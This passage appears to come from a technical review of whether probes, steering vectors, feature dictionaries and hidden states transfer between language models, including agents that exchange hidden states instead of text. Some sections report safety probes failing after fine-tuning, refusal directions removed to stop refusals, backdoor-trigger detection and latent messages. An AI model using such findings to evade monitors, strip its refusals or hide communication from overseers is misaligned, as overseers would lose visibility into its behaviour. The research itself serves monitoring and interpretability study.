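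Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that "exclusive" refers to how a model represents a concept, not to whether it has the concept. Llama may well have the concept of alignment with the Communist Party, but no single direction that matches Qwen's. The researchers also used the shared features to translate a direction that made Llama flatter its users into one that made Qwen do the same. They did this by replacing Llama's decoder vectors with their Qwen counterparts.

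In a standard crosscoder, both models contribute to each activation, so part of their agreement is automatic. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, tested whether models agree when each one chooses its active features independently. They trained one dictionary for four separately developed base models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. On average, all four models shared 59 of the 128 features that each selected for a token. The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries for each model. Because training rewarded this agreement, the result shows that a common set of features is possible, but not that the models would arrive at the same set on their own.

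The models also used the shared features somewhat differently. When Ognev and colleagues scored how each feature affected a model's output, the scores had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models.

They then froze the dictionary and fitted a new encoder and decoder for each of several other models. For Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a descendant of one of the original four, the frozen dictionary explained 100.6% as much variance as a dictionary trained for that model alone. For Hunyuan-1.8B, from an unrelated developer, the figure was 101.0%. Shared ancestry made no visible difference to this measure, but the measure doesn't show whether the models use the same coordinates, because each model's fitted encoder and decoder compensate for any difference.

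### What the dictionary misses

The better of the two Gemma crosscoders left 12.4% of the variance in the hidden states unexplained, and the other, the L1 version, left about 16%. The unexplained variance could include much of what fine-tuning changed, since that change may be small.

Minder and colleagues tested this by putting the base model's hidden state into the chat model at layer 13 and letting the chat model continue from there. They used KL divergence to measure how far the chat model's output probabilities moved from their usual values. This divergence was more than three times as large near the start of a response as over the whole response.

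They then swapped in the chat model's version of the part of the hidden state that the crosscoder could reconstruct, and kept the base model's version of the part it couldn't. This closed 78% of the gap near the start of the response, but only 59% over the whole response. Swapping only the part the crosscoder couldn't reconstruct did slightly better over the whole response but much worse near the start. The crosscoder captured most of what sets up the chat model's answer, but it missed at least as much of the later difference as it captured.

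In a simpler test, the researchers ignored the dictionary and used the chat model's hidden states only at the formatting markers and the base model's everywhere else. This worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the more chat-specific half of the top 3,176 features. At this layer, much of the difference between the two Gemma models is concentrated at a few positions in the text.

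## Reusing probes, steering vectors and feature dictionaries on related models

Minder and colleagues trained their crosscoders on both models at once, so the crosscoders could compensate for differences between the models' coordinates. A more direct test of compatibility is to fit a tool to one model, apply it unchanged to another, and compare it with a tool fitted to the second model. Researchers have done this with probes, which read a property from a hidden state; steering vectors, which change behaviour when added to a hidden state; and sparse autoencoders, the single-model forerunners of crosscoders.

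These tools aren't equally sensitive to change. Suppose a base model's hidden state for some token is h and its descendant's is h + δ. The base model's probe, with vector w and offset b, then gives

w · (h + δ) + b = (w · h + b) + w · δ

Only the part of the change in the hidden state that lies along the probe's weight vector w affects a linear probe's score. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the whole state, so changes in many other directions affect it too.

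Researchers usually report a probe's AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Chance gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1. If fine-tuning raises every score by the same amount, the AUC stays the same, but a cutoff chosen on the base model will flag too many examples.

### Sparse autoencoders on chat models

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Kissane and colleagues, who trained one sparse autoencoder on Mistral-7B and another on its chat version. They then replaced the chat model's hidden states at a middle layer with each autoencoder's reconstruction. The chat model kept 98.85% of its ability to predict the next token with the base model's autoencoder and 99.01% with its own.

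The reconstructions differed more than these scores suggest. The base autoencoder explained 60.9% of the variance in the chat model's hidden states, compared with 69.2% for the chat model's own autoencoder. Most of the extra detail it lost had little effect on the next token. These figures exclude tokens with unusually large hidden states (fewer than 1% of the total), which the base autoencoder could not reconstruct. Transfer also failed for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose chat and base weights differ more than usual.

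Tsatsos also cites a 2026 study in which Galichin and colleagues tested pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The base models' dictionaries reconstructed the chat models' states 7% to 8% worse. These dictionaries' features were still relevant in the chat models but activated in different patterns.

### Probes on fine-tuned models

Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied each probe to two descendants of its base model. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the same base on 800,000 examples curated with its larger model R1. The prompts came from XSTest, a dataset in which harmless requests, such as how to kill a Python process, use the same alarming words as harmful ones.

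The probes' AUC on the base models ranged from 0.878 to 0.931. It changed by −0.011 to +0.010 on the reasoning models and by −0.006 to +0.027 on the chat models, even though the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. If rotation were the only source of loss and the two groups of prompts formed round clouds of equal size, a probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation between them after a rotation of θ, or 87% at 30 degrees. On the reasoning models, the transferred probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation achieved by probes trained on those models. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that the probes ignore.

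The cutoffs transferred less well. On a second set of prompts, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. AUC on these prompts fell by at most 0.015, so the probes still ranked them almost as well.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports much less favourable results. Duan trained probes on two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, at six layers and for four kinds of content. Duan then either quantized the models, storing their weights with fewer bits, or fine-tuned them with LoRA. QLoRA combines the two by training an adapter on a quantized model.

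| Update to the model | Probes that lost at least 0.05 AUC | Probes left with AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three types | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 53.8% | 13.75% |

How often a probe failed depended heavily on what it detected. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 AUC, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for a set of prompts from XSTest. Tsatsos used the same XSTest set, so the two studies' results agree where they overlap. The content a probe detects seems to matter more than the amount of fine-tuning, since small adapters spoiled many personal-information probes while fine-tuning on 800,000 examples barely affected the XSTest probes.

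Duan suggests that fine-tuning easily displaces fine-grained properties, such as the presence of a phone number, because they may lie along directions in which hidden states vary little. The choice of fine-tuning data also contributed, because two of the seven fine-tuned versions were trained specifically to rewrite text without personal information. The effect varied by layer, with LoRA damaging probes at most depths and QLoRA damaging them most in the middle layers. Tsatsos, by contrast, selected the layer where the two groups of prompts were easiest to separate.

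The updated models usually still encoded the information that the probes had detected. When Duan trained new probes on these models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. In a separate test, a linear map from the updated model's hidden states back to the original's, fitted on unlabelled text, repaired all 111 degraded probes. Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained half its lost AUC or rose above 0.70. This is a lenient standard, but the privacy probes returned almost exactly to their original level. In these cases, the fine-tuned models were still compatible with the originals, but only through a linear map.

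Probes can also keep working through much of pretraining. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) covers probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. One probe, trained on the Apertus-8B checkpoint at 400,000 steps, still had an AUC of 0.74 on the final checkpoint, more than two million steps later. Another type of probe's AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints of its model. The paper attributes the successful transfer to the architecture, independent of specific weights, but each test used checkpoints from a single training run. Supporting that explanation would require a test on a model with the same architecture and new random initial weights.

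### Steering vectors that transfer and ones that don't

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared steering vectors for truthfulness and refusal in Llama 3.1 8B and its descendants. Adding the truthfulness vector can make a model label a false statement as true, and subtracting it can do the reverse. The base model's vector scored 0.66 to 0.90 on Meta's chat model across six sets of statements, on a scale where 1 is a complete change of answer. The chat model's own vector scored 0.62 to 0.88, and the two vectors' scores never differed by more than 0.04 on the same set.

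The results for refusal were different. Du and colleagues removed a refusal direction from the hidden states of Meta's chat model to try to stop it from refusing harmful requests, and added the direction to try to make it refuse harmless ones. They tried directions from the chat model itself, the base model, and Tulu 3 SFT, which another team had fine-tuned from the same base.

| Source of the refusal direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
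|---|---|---|
| No change to the chat model | 98% | 0% |
| The chat model itself | 1% | 100% |
| Its sibling, Tulu 3 SFT | 36% | 98% |
| The base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction was almost useless in the chat model, even though the chat model was fine-tuned from that base. This may be weak evidence about whether the two models share coordinates, because the base model refused only 21% of harmful requests and so had little refusal mechanism from which to extract a direction. Fine-tuning seems to have created most of that mechanism, and it created similar ones in the two sibling models.

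The sibling's direction worked better for causing refusals than for preventing them, possibly for a geometric reason. If two unit vectors are at an angle θ, adding one moves the state by cos θ along the other, but removing one takes away only cos² θ of a component along the other. At 60 degrees, these factors are a half and a quarter. Scaling up the added vector can compensate for the angle, but removal can't be strengthened in the same way because it already eliminates everything along the removed direction.

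A direction can also exist in both models but affect the behavior of only one. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) studies backtracking, in which a reasoning model abandons a line of thought and tries another. A steering vector computed from the base model's hidden states was about as effective at making the reasoning model backtrack as the reasoning model's own vector, and both worked best around layer 10 of 32. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The models apparently share the direction, but only the reasoning model has learned to backtrack in response to it.

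### Models that describe hidden states in words

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about hidden states. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each one from a copy of the model it would examine, using LoRA and about a million training examples. The oracle's prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add a hidden state v from the examined model to the oracle's own state h at each placeholder:

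h_new = h + |h| v / |v|

This makes the added vector as long as the state it is added to. During training, v always came from the original model. Karvonen and colleagues then used the oracle on fine-tuned copies of that model without training the oracle further. The oracle and a fine-tuned copy are siblings, so the vector passed between them is a form of latent message, with a receiver trained to read vectors from their common ancestor.

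One test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading the model's internals. In another test, versions of Llama 3.3 70B followed hidden instructions, and the oracle identified those instructions in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

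An oracle might succeed by reconstructing the prompt from the hidden states and then reasoning about the text. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, then gave the oracle hidden states from a prompt that contained only a person's name. Oracles for the open models correctly answered about 14% of questions on details such as the person's favourite food, compared with 5% for untrained copies. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The fine-tuned models correctly answered over 80% of such questions when asked directly.

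The gap between 14% and 80% can't be attributed to transfer alone, because the hidden states for a name may contain few of the facts that the model can retrieve when asked. Linear probes reached only 25% on a related dataset. Training an oracle on the fine-tuned copy itself would show how much of the gap comes from the change of model. Each copy had also learned only one narrow skill or set of facts, so the results may not extend to descendants with extensive further training.

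Oracles often guess wrongly. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reduced invented details and vague answers by using better training questions and hidden states from several layers. On the secret-word task, they reported 46.6% accuracy when reading a single token. They then drew ten answers per question and kept only the questions on which at least eight answers agreed, which left 19.4% of the questions, with 94.3% of the answers correct. The best single layer for one model was 62% of the way through, and adding the neighbouring layers helped most on tasks that compared two models.

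Some researchers avoid the need for transfer by making a new reader for each model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) audited a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a reader that started as a copy of that version. The reader's descriptions helped reveal the cause of the misalignment, but the audit doesn't show whether a reader made from the original model would have worked. Depth mattered here too. A reader trained on activations from just before the middle of the model mentioned the underlying cause, while one trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular symptoms.

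### Moving tools between independently trained models

Without shared coordinates, a direction copied from one model to another should almost never work. Tsatsos describes the closest test without a map between models, a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. They trained models to behave badly when given a trigger, and found a direction in the hidden states that detected this. The direction also worked on models with different hidden goals, but only if they had the same base model.

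A learned map between models can restore much of the effect of a transferred probe or steering vector. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted linear maps with a constant shift between Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted the maps on 12,800 ordinary texts without labels for truthfulness or sentiment, the two concepts they planned to transfer. The mapped probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUC of the receiving model's own probes. The mapped steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors when both were applied at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. Steering lost more than probing in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

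AUC makes losses look small when the original probe is nearly perfect. Tsatsos's test instead measures the separation between groups. On that measure, Sadeghi and Becker's mapped probes kept 65% to 79% of their original separation, while the probes that Tsatsos moved from base to reasoning models without a map kept 88% to 98%. The concepts and models differ, so the exact gap means little, but shared ancestry apparently preserved more of the separation than a fitted map did.

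Earlier work mostly moved tools between models of different sizes in the same family. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) used learned maps to transfer a refusal-suppressing vector between the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. In both directions, the transferred vector worked about as well as one computed in the receiving model, though each score averaged only 15 responses. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) uses similar maps to transfer sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors. Sadeghi and Becker also cite 2025 work by Oozeer and colleagues on transferring steering vectors with learned maps.

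### How much of the hidden state these tests cover

A probe can work even when most of the hidden state doesn't match. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained only 13% to 47% of the variance in the receiving model's hidden states on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment, yet the mapped probes worked well. A latent message, however, has to carry names, numbers and the relations between them, which may depend on the variance that the maps missed. Steering also tolerates an imperfect match, because the receiving model still computes its own hidden state and the vector only pushes it in one direction.

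Du and colleagues came closer to testing the whole state by transplanting it between models at one token in one layer. They gave the receiving model a false statement, such as one that puts Seattle in France, and inserted a state that the other model had computed from a true statement. States from the base model almost always moved the fine-tuned models towards calling the false statement true. States from the fine-tuned models often failed to have this effect in the base model, so compatibility can depend on which model supplies the state, even between a model and its direct descendant.

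## Whether a linear map connects independently trained models

Suppose model B's hidden states are model A's rotated by 90 degrees, so that where A has (x, y), B has (−y, x). A probe for A with weights (1, 0) reads the first number. If A's state for a sentence is (3, 1), the probe gives 3. B's state for the same sentence is (−1, 3), so the probe gives −1. B's state contains the same information, but the value the probe reads from A is B's second number.

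A few sentences that both models have read are enough to find the rotation. If A's state for another sentence is (2, 1) and B's is (−1, 2), the only rotation that fits is 90 degrees. One reflection also fits this pair, but a second sentence rules it out. Rotating the probe by 90 degrees gives (0, 1), which gives the correct value of 3 when applied to B's state for the original sentence. A general linear map has four unknown numbers here and each sentence gives two equations, so two sentences determine it unless their states lie on one line through the origin.

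### Fitting a map in thousands of dimensions

Researchers fit the map to pairs of hidden states, which they collect by running both models on the same text and recording each model's state at the same token. If each state has 4,096 numbers, fitting a linear map with a constant shift requires at least 4,097 pairs. In practice it requires many more, because the states are noisy and vary little in most directions. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* used ten million tokens to fit its maps between base models.

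Put A's states in the rows of a matrix X and B's in the rows of Y, and subtract the average state from each. The least-squares map is the W that makes |XW − Y|² as small as possible:

W = (XᵀX)⁻¹ XᵀY

If some of A's numbers nearly duplicate others, inverting XᵀX is unstable, so researchers often add a small multiple of the identity matrix to it first. This is called ridge regression. *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (Heo, Shafipour and colleagues, 2026) uses it for maps between KV caches.

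Finding the best rotation is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. The solution uses the singular value decomposition, which factors a matrix into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation:

XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, and then W = UVᵀ

The solution keeps the two rotations and drops the stretch Σ. On the data used for fitting, a rotation can never have a smaller error than a general linear map. A good fit with a rotation is therefore stronger evidence that two models have similar geometry.

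The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variance in B's states that the mapped states explain. A high R² doesn't guarantee that B can use the mapped states. If one direction accounts for 90% of the variance, a map that gets only that direction right has an R² of 0.9, even if B's later layers depend mostly on other directions. In 12 tests with KV caches, Heo and colleagues found a correlation of −0.20 between R² and the accuracy that the receiving model kept on one benchmark.

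### Similarity scores that ignore rotation

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models without fitting a map. It starts from K = XXᵀ, a table of how similar each pair of texts is inside model A, and the corresponding table L = YYᵀ for model B. The score is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (|K| |L|)

where ⟨K, L⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. If a rotation R changes A's states from X to XR, the table becomes XRRᵀXᵀ, which is XXᵀ again. The two models in the opening example therefore have a CKA of exactly 1, although A's probe fails on B. Even a perfect score can't establish raw compatibility, only compatibility up to a rotation and a change of scale.

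A low CKA score doesn't rule out a linear map either. If states vary equally in two directions, stretching one direction by a factor of ten lowers their CKA with the original states to about 0.71, but a linear map can undo the stretch completely.

Relative representations, which Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2022, use the same invariance to exchange vectors. As Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, explains, both models embed an agreed set of texts called anchors. Each model then describes a new text z by its similarity to every anchor:

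r(z) = [cos(z, a₁), cos(z, a₂), …, cos(z, a_k)]

Rotating a model's vectors doesn't change the similarities between them, so a component trained on lists of these similarities from one model can accept lists from another. An ordinary language model's layers can't use these lists because they take hidden states as input.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on one shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even if they differ in architecture, training data or type of input. They tested it by giving captions to language models and the matching images to vision models, and found that more capable language models had representations more similar to those of the vision models. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure (2026)*,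 this trend was clear when similarity was measured by the overlap between nearest neighbours, but very weak when it was measured by CKA.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons why larger models can seem more alike than they are. First, wider models have a higher CKA baseline, which is the score that unrelated representations would get. For n samples of random, unrelated vectors with d numbers each, it is about d/(n + d), or 0.8 with this test's 1,024 samples and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Real hidden states vary mostly in far fewer directions, so their baseline is lower, but it still rises with width. Second, researchers usually report the best score among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from.

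To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times so that they no longer matched the images, and recomputed the best score each time. They counted only similarity above the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. The correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision models then fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When a score based on the best rotation replaced CKA, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, and with shared nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

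In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues dispute the idea that the agreement is only local. They linked all the items in each model with a minimum spanning tree, which joins everything with the smallest total length of connections, and counted the connections that two models shared. This global measure rose with capability much as neighbour overlap did, and the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.97 across 204 pairs of models.

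You et al. then gave each shared neighbour or connection less weight if the corresponding distance differed between the models. At a setting where a 10% difference cuts the weight to 39%, the two scores fell to 39% and 35% of their original values. At a setting ten times stricter, they fell to about 6%. These figures would fit an average difference of roughly 15% to 20% between corresponding distances. If so, no rotation could match the models exactly, though one might come fairly close.

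These tests compare language models with vision models, and two language models probably have more in common. Agreement about neighbours also doesn't imply that a linear map exists, because smoothly bending a space can keep most neighbours in place, and no linear map can undo the bend. To find out whether a linear map connects two language models, researchers have to fit one and use it.

### Translating text embeddings

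A linear map recovers less as the receiver's task becomes more demanding. One of the easiest tasks is recognizing which text a vector came from. Search systems find related text by comparing text embeddings, single vectors that each represent a whole passage. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a method that translates one model's embeddings into another's without paired data.

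The translator is a neural network trained on a million embeddings from each model, with different texts for each model. A second network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, while the translator learns to produce embeddings that the second network classifies as real. Translating an embedding into the other model's space and back must also recover the original, and translation must preserve the similarities between texts. Without these last two requirements, the translator could produce a realistic embedding that represents the wrong text.

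For GTE and GTR, two embedding models built on different pretrained networks, the translated vector was closer to the correct vector than to any other in a set of 8,192 in 91% of cases. Translation raised the average cosine similarity to the correct vector from 0.04 to 0.75. The same translator did worse on unfamiliar text, matching only 12% of medical records correctly.

Dar replaced vec2vec's nonlinear neural network with a nearly orthogonal linear map. The method, mini-vec2vec, clusters each model's embeddings and matches the clusters by their similarities to one another. It uses the matched clusters as anchors to find approximate pairs of embeddings, fits a map to those pairs by solving the Procrustes problem, and then alternates between improving the matches and the map. With 60,000 texts and less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, it chose the right text 96% to 100% of the time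 across 20 translations among five models. A nearly orthogonal linear map is therefore enough for this task.

However, a map can place a vector closer to its counterpart than to any other text's vector and still get many details wrong, because choosing one text out of 8,192 requires only 13 bits of information. The average cosine similarity after Dar's map was only 0.49 to 0.71, partly because Dar subtracts the average vector, which makes up much of every embedding.

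### Mapping the last hidden state

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, tested whether one language model's output head works on another model's hidden states. The output head is the final matrix, which turns a hidden state into a score for each possible next token. Gorbett and Jana fitted a linear map with a shift on 4,000 examples and trained nothing else. The table gives the results on 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. With so few questions, differences of a few points mean little.

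| Model that processes the text | Model that supplies the output head | First model alone | Second model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | 70% | 58% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 1B | 70% | 42% | 69% |
| Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | 58% | 70% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 7B | 42% | 70% | 28% |

The combined model's accuracy depends mainly on the first model, which processes the text. Qwen lost almost no accuracy with a Llama head, while both Llama models lost 10 to 14 points with Qwen's head. Some combinations could also write coherent text, but combinations whose first model had fewer than four billion parameters did poorly.

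There is a mathematical reason to expect a linear map at this point in the network. An output head assigns each token i a vector u_i, and the difference between the log-probabilities of tokens i and j is (u_i − u_j) · h. If two models with the same vocabulary predict the same probabilities, these differences must be equal. Stack enough of them into matrices D_A and D_B, and

D_A h_A = D_B h_B

If D_A has full rank, h_A is a linear function of h_B. The argument requires only that the two models' predictions match, so the models could compute those predictions in entirely different ways. It also applies only to the last hidden state. Gorbett and Jana found that linear alignment failed almost entirely at early and middle layers and appeared only in the last one or two. They attribute this late alignment to a shared output geometry, not to shared reasoning.

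That result is less favorable than the earlier findings on probes and steering vectors. Sadeghi and Becker's maps between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models explained less than half the variance, but still transferred most of the information a probe uses. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) suggests that models are hard to align partly because each layer is matched with only one other. Its maps learn which layers of one model correspond to which layers of the other. Across 42 pairings of seven models from three families, they reconstructed hidden states better than fixed layer pairings did, especially between families or between models of different depths.

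### Continuing from a mapped state

Model stitching tests more of the network. Researchers run the first layers of one model, map the hidden states into the second model, and run its later layers on them. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* did this with pairs of different-sized models from the same family. It trained maps in both directions to reproduce the receiving model's hidden states and to undo each other. The table gives the next-token prediction error, and the last column converts the increase in error into perplexity.

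| First model and layer | Second model and layer | Second model's own loss | Loss after stitching | Perplexity multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, 3 | Pythia 160M, 4 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 2.3 |
| Pythia 160M, 4 | Pythia 70M, 3 | 3.60 | 4.21 | 1.8 |
| GPT-2 small, 6 | GPT-2 medium, 10 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 1.4 |
| GPT-2 medium, 10 | GPT-2 small, 6 | 3.07 | 3.35 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 20 | Gemma 2 9B, 33 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.5 |
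| Gemma 2 9B, 33 | Gemma 2 2B, 20 | 2.52 | 2.73 | 1.2 |

For some pairs, the paper overstates how close these losses are to the originals. Gemma 2 2B has a loss of 2.52 on its own, so passing its states to the 9B model made the predictions much worse than running the 2B model to the end. Only the stitch from GPT-2 small to medium matched the smaller model's own performance.

Mapping a state to the other model and back raised the loss much less, by less than 1% for the smaller models. But the other model never computes anything with the state during a round trip, so the result shows only that the maps can nearly undo each other, which was part of their training. It does not show that the other model could have used the state.

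A linear map also transfers some features better than others. In GPT-2, features for sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while features for meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. Jiralerspong and Bricken found features that changed the behaviour of either Llama or Qwen but had a quite different effect in the other model, even when transferred with a linear map trained directly on the two models' hidden states.

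In every pair in the table, the relative loss was greater when a small model's states went into a larger one. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* offers a possible explanation. Its hypothesis is that models with the same tokenizer and training data have hidden states related by a linear map with a shift. Both models are supposed to draw on one large set of features, which each compresses into its own space. If u is the shared description of a text, and P_S and P_T are the two compressions, then, leaving out the constant shifts,

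h_S = P_S u and h_T = P_T u

The map from S to T estimates u from h_S and then applies P_T. The result is exact only if S has kept everything that T uses. A smaller model has less room, so it usually drops something. The two layers must also use the same features with the same strengths, which becomes less likely as the models diverge.

Some of the paper's evidence for the hypothesis is weak. The paper fits a linear map from the feature vectors of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B to those of one for Gemma 2 2B, each with 16,384 features. The remaining error was 114. If the feature vectors have length one, as is usual, a map that explained nothing would leave an error of 128, and a fit to 3,584 columns of unrelated numbers would leave about 113. The paper's steering experiments are better evidence, but steering can work even when the match is imperfect.

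In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) replaced the receiving model's whole hidden state instead of adding a vector to it. They fitted a linear map from layer 8 of Pythia 160M to layer 16 of Pythia 410M. After they scaled all the states to the same length, the map had an R² of 0.88 and the mapped states had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with Pythia 410M's real states. They then gave both models 396 questions that require several steps of reasoning, along with the text needed to answer them.

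| State inserted into the larger model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8% |
| Its own state, put back | 8.8% |
| Mapped state | 0.3% |
| Mapped state, scaled to the usual length | 0.8% |
| Mapped state from a different question | 0.6% |
| Random vector of the usual length | 0% |

Putting the model's own state back changed nothing, so the insertion itself did no harm. The mapped states were far too short, but correcting their length hardly helped. They performed about as badly as states from the wrong question. Adding a small amount of the mapped state to the model's own gave 9.3%, which is indistinguishable from no change.

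The experiment covers one pair of small models that could rarely answer the questions even without transfer, so it can't rule out useful transfer between better models. It does show that transfer can fail almost completely even when the cosine similarity is 0.97. One likely reason is that hidden states for different texts can share a large component, which raises the similarity but carries no information specific to the question.

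### Whether shared data and architecture explain the success

Linear maps between Llama and Qwen can transfer probes and last-layer states, so two models don't need the same developer or training set for a linear map to connect them. Overlap in data could still explain much of the success, since developers draw on much of the same public text. In Gorbett and Jana's 34 pairings, the quality of the generated text correlated at 0.90 with how often the two tokenizers produced identical tokens. But models with similar tokenizers often come from the same family and so share data and design. A cleaner test, which none of these studies ran, would be to train models with the same architecture on unrelated data and models with different architectures on the same data.

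The evidence on raw compatibility is clearer for embedding models, which Jha and colleagues also compared without translation. GTE, E5 and Stella are all built on BERT, and their vectors for the same text had average cosine similarities of 0.38 to 0.68. That was enough to find the right text out of 8,192 at least 99% of the time. Granite is built on RoBERTa, which has almost the same architecture as BERT but separately trained weights. The similarity between its vectors and those of the BERT-based models was only 0.01 to 0.02, and matching them did no better than chance. If the three BERT-based models began from one checkpoint, as their similarity suggests, shared ancestry kept their coordinates close through separate fine-tuning. Granite did not have those coordinates, despite its similar architecture and identical purpose.

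## Passing hidden states and caches between copies and fine-tuned versions of one model

Two copies of one model can use each other's KV caches unchanged. The cache for a passage depends on the text before it as well as the passage itself. If the sender's prompt began with instructions to act as a critic, those instructions affected every later key and value, and the receiver continues as if it had read them.

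In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) built a system on this principle, LatentMAS. All the agents in a run use the same model, one of five from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. In one arrangement, four agents plan, criticize, refine and solve a problem in turn, and each passes its cache for every layer to the next agent. Only the last agent writes text. The others reason by feeding the hidden state from their last layer back in as the next input, for up to 80 steps.

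In this arrangement, LatentMAS was 2.8% more accurate on average than the same agents exchanging text, and about four times as fast. Much of the speedup comes from replacing thousands of written tokens with a few dozen of these steps. Zou and colleagues also prove that passing the cache loses nothing compared with giving the next agent the previous agent's outputs directly. The proof does not address the quality of the "thoughts" stored in the cache.

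### Different layers of one model

The thinking loop runs into a mismatch inside a single model. The first layer normally receives token embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token, while the last layer produces hidden states for the output head. All the layers share one residual stream, which carries different information at different depths, and at a different scale. Because the stream is shared, the mismatch isn't an arbitrary difference in coordinates like the one between two training runs. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B, last-layer hidden states are on average about 140 times as long as token embeddings.

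LatentMAS corrects for this with a linear map, fitted by least squares, from the vectors the output head uses to score tokens to the vectors that represent the same tokens at the input. The map requires no training, and it raised accuracy by 2.3 to 5.3 points on three tests. But some models use the same table of vectors for input and output, so their fitted map is the identity matrix, which changes nothing.

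StateBridge also runs every agent on the same weights, but it passes last-layer hidden states instead of a cache. After the sender writes its message, StateBridge takes the hidden states for the last 64 tokens and the ordinary embeddings of those tokens. It centres both sets and rescales them to vary equally in every direction. It then rotates the states to match the embeddings as closely as possible, and gives them the embeddings' original scale and position. Finally, it sets each vector to the length of a typical embedding and moves it 30% of the way towards the nearest token's embedding. StateBridge puts these 64 vectors before the receiver's own prompt.

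On five tests with Qwen3-4B, StateBridge averaged 82.4%, compared with 78.9% for agents that exchanged text. The average fell to 79.5% without the length correction and to 48.8% when random vectors replaced the message.

It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from information in the hidden states. With only 64 points in a space of thousands of dimensions, a rotation can map almost any rescaled set of states onto almost any rescaled set of embeddings. The aligned vectors may therefore be close to the embeddings of the written tokens, which would be much like sending the end of the message as text. Peng and colleagues give an example in which the receiver mentioned koilonychia, a nail deformity, although the last 16 tokens of the message did not. But those tokens named Plummer-Vinson syndrome, and koilonychia is a classic sign of it, so the receiver could have made the connection from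 its own knowledge.

Peng and colleagues also found that LatentMAS averaged only 55.1% with OLMo3-7B-Think, compared with 73.9% for text. They attribute this to injecting the cache at every layer, but all the agents ran the same weights, so the cache should have fitted perfectly. It seems more likely that the problem came from the last-layer states that LatentMAS feeds back into the first layer.

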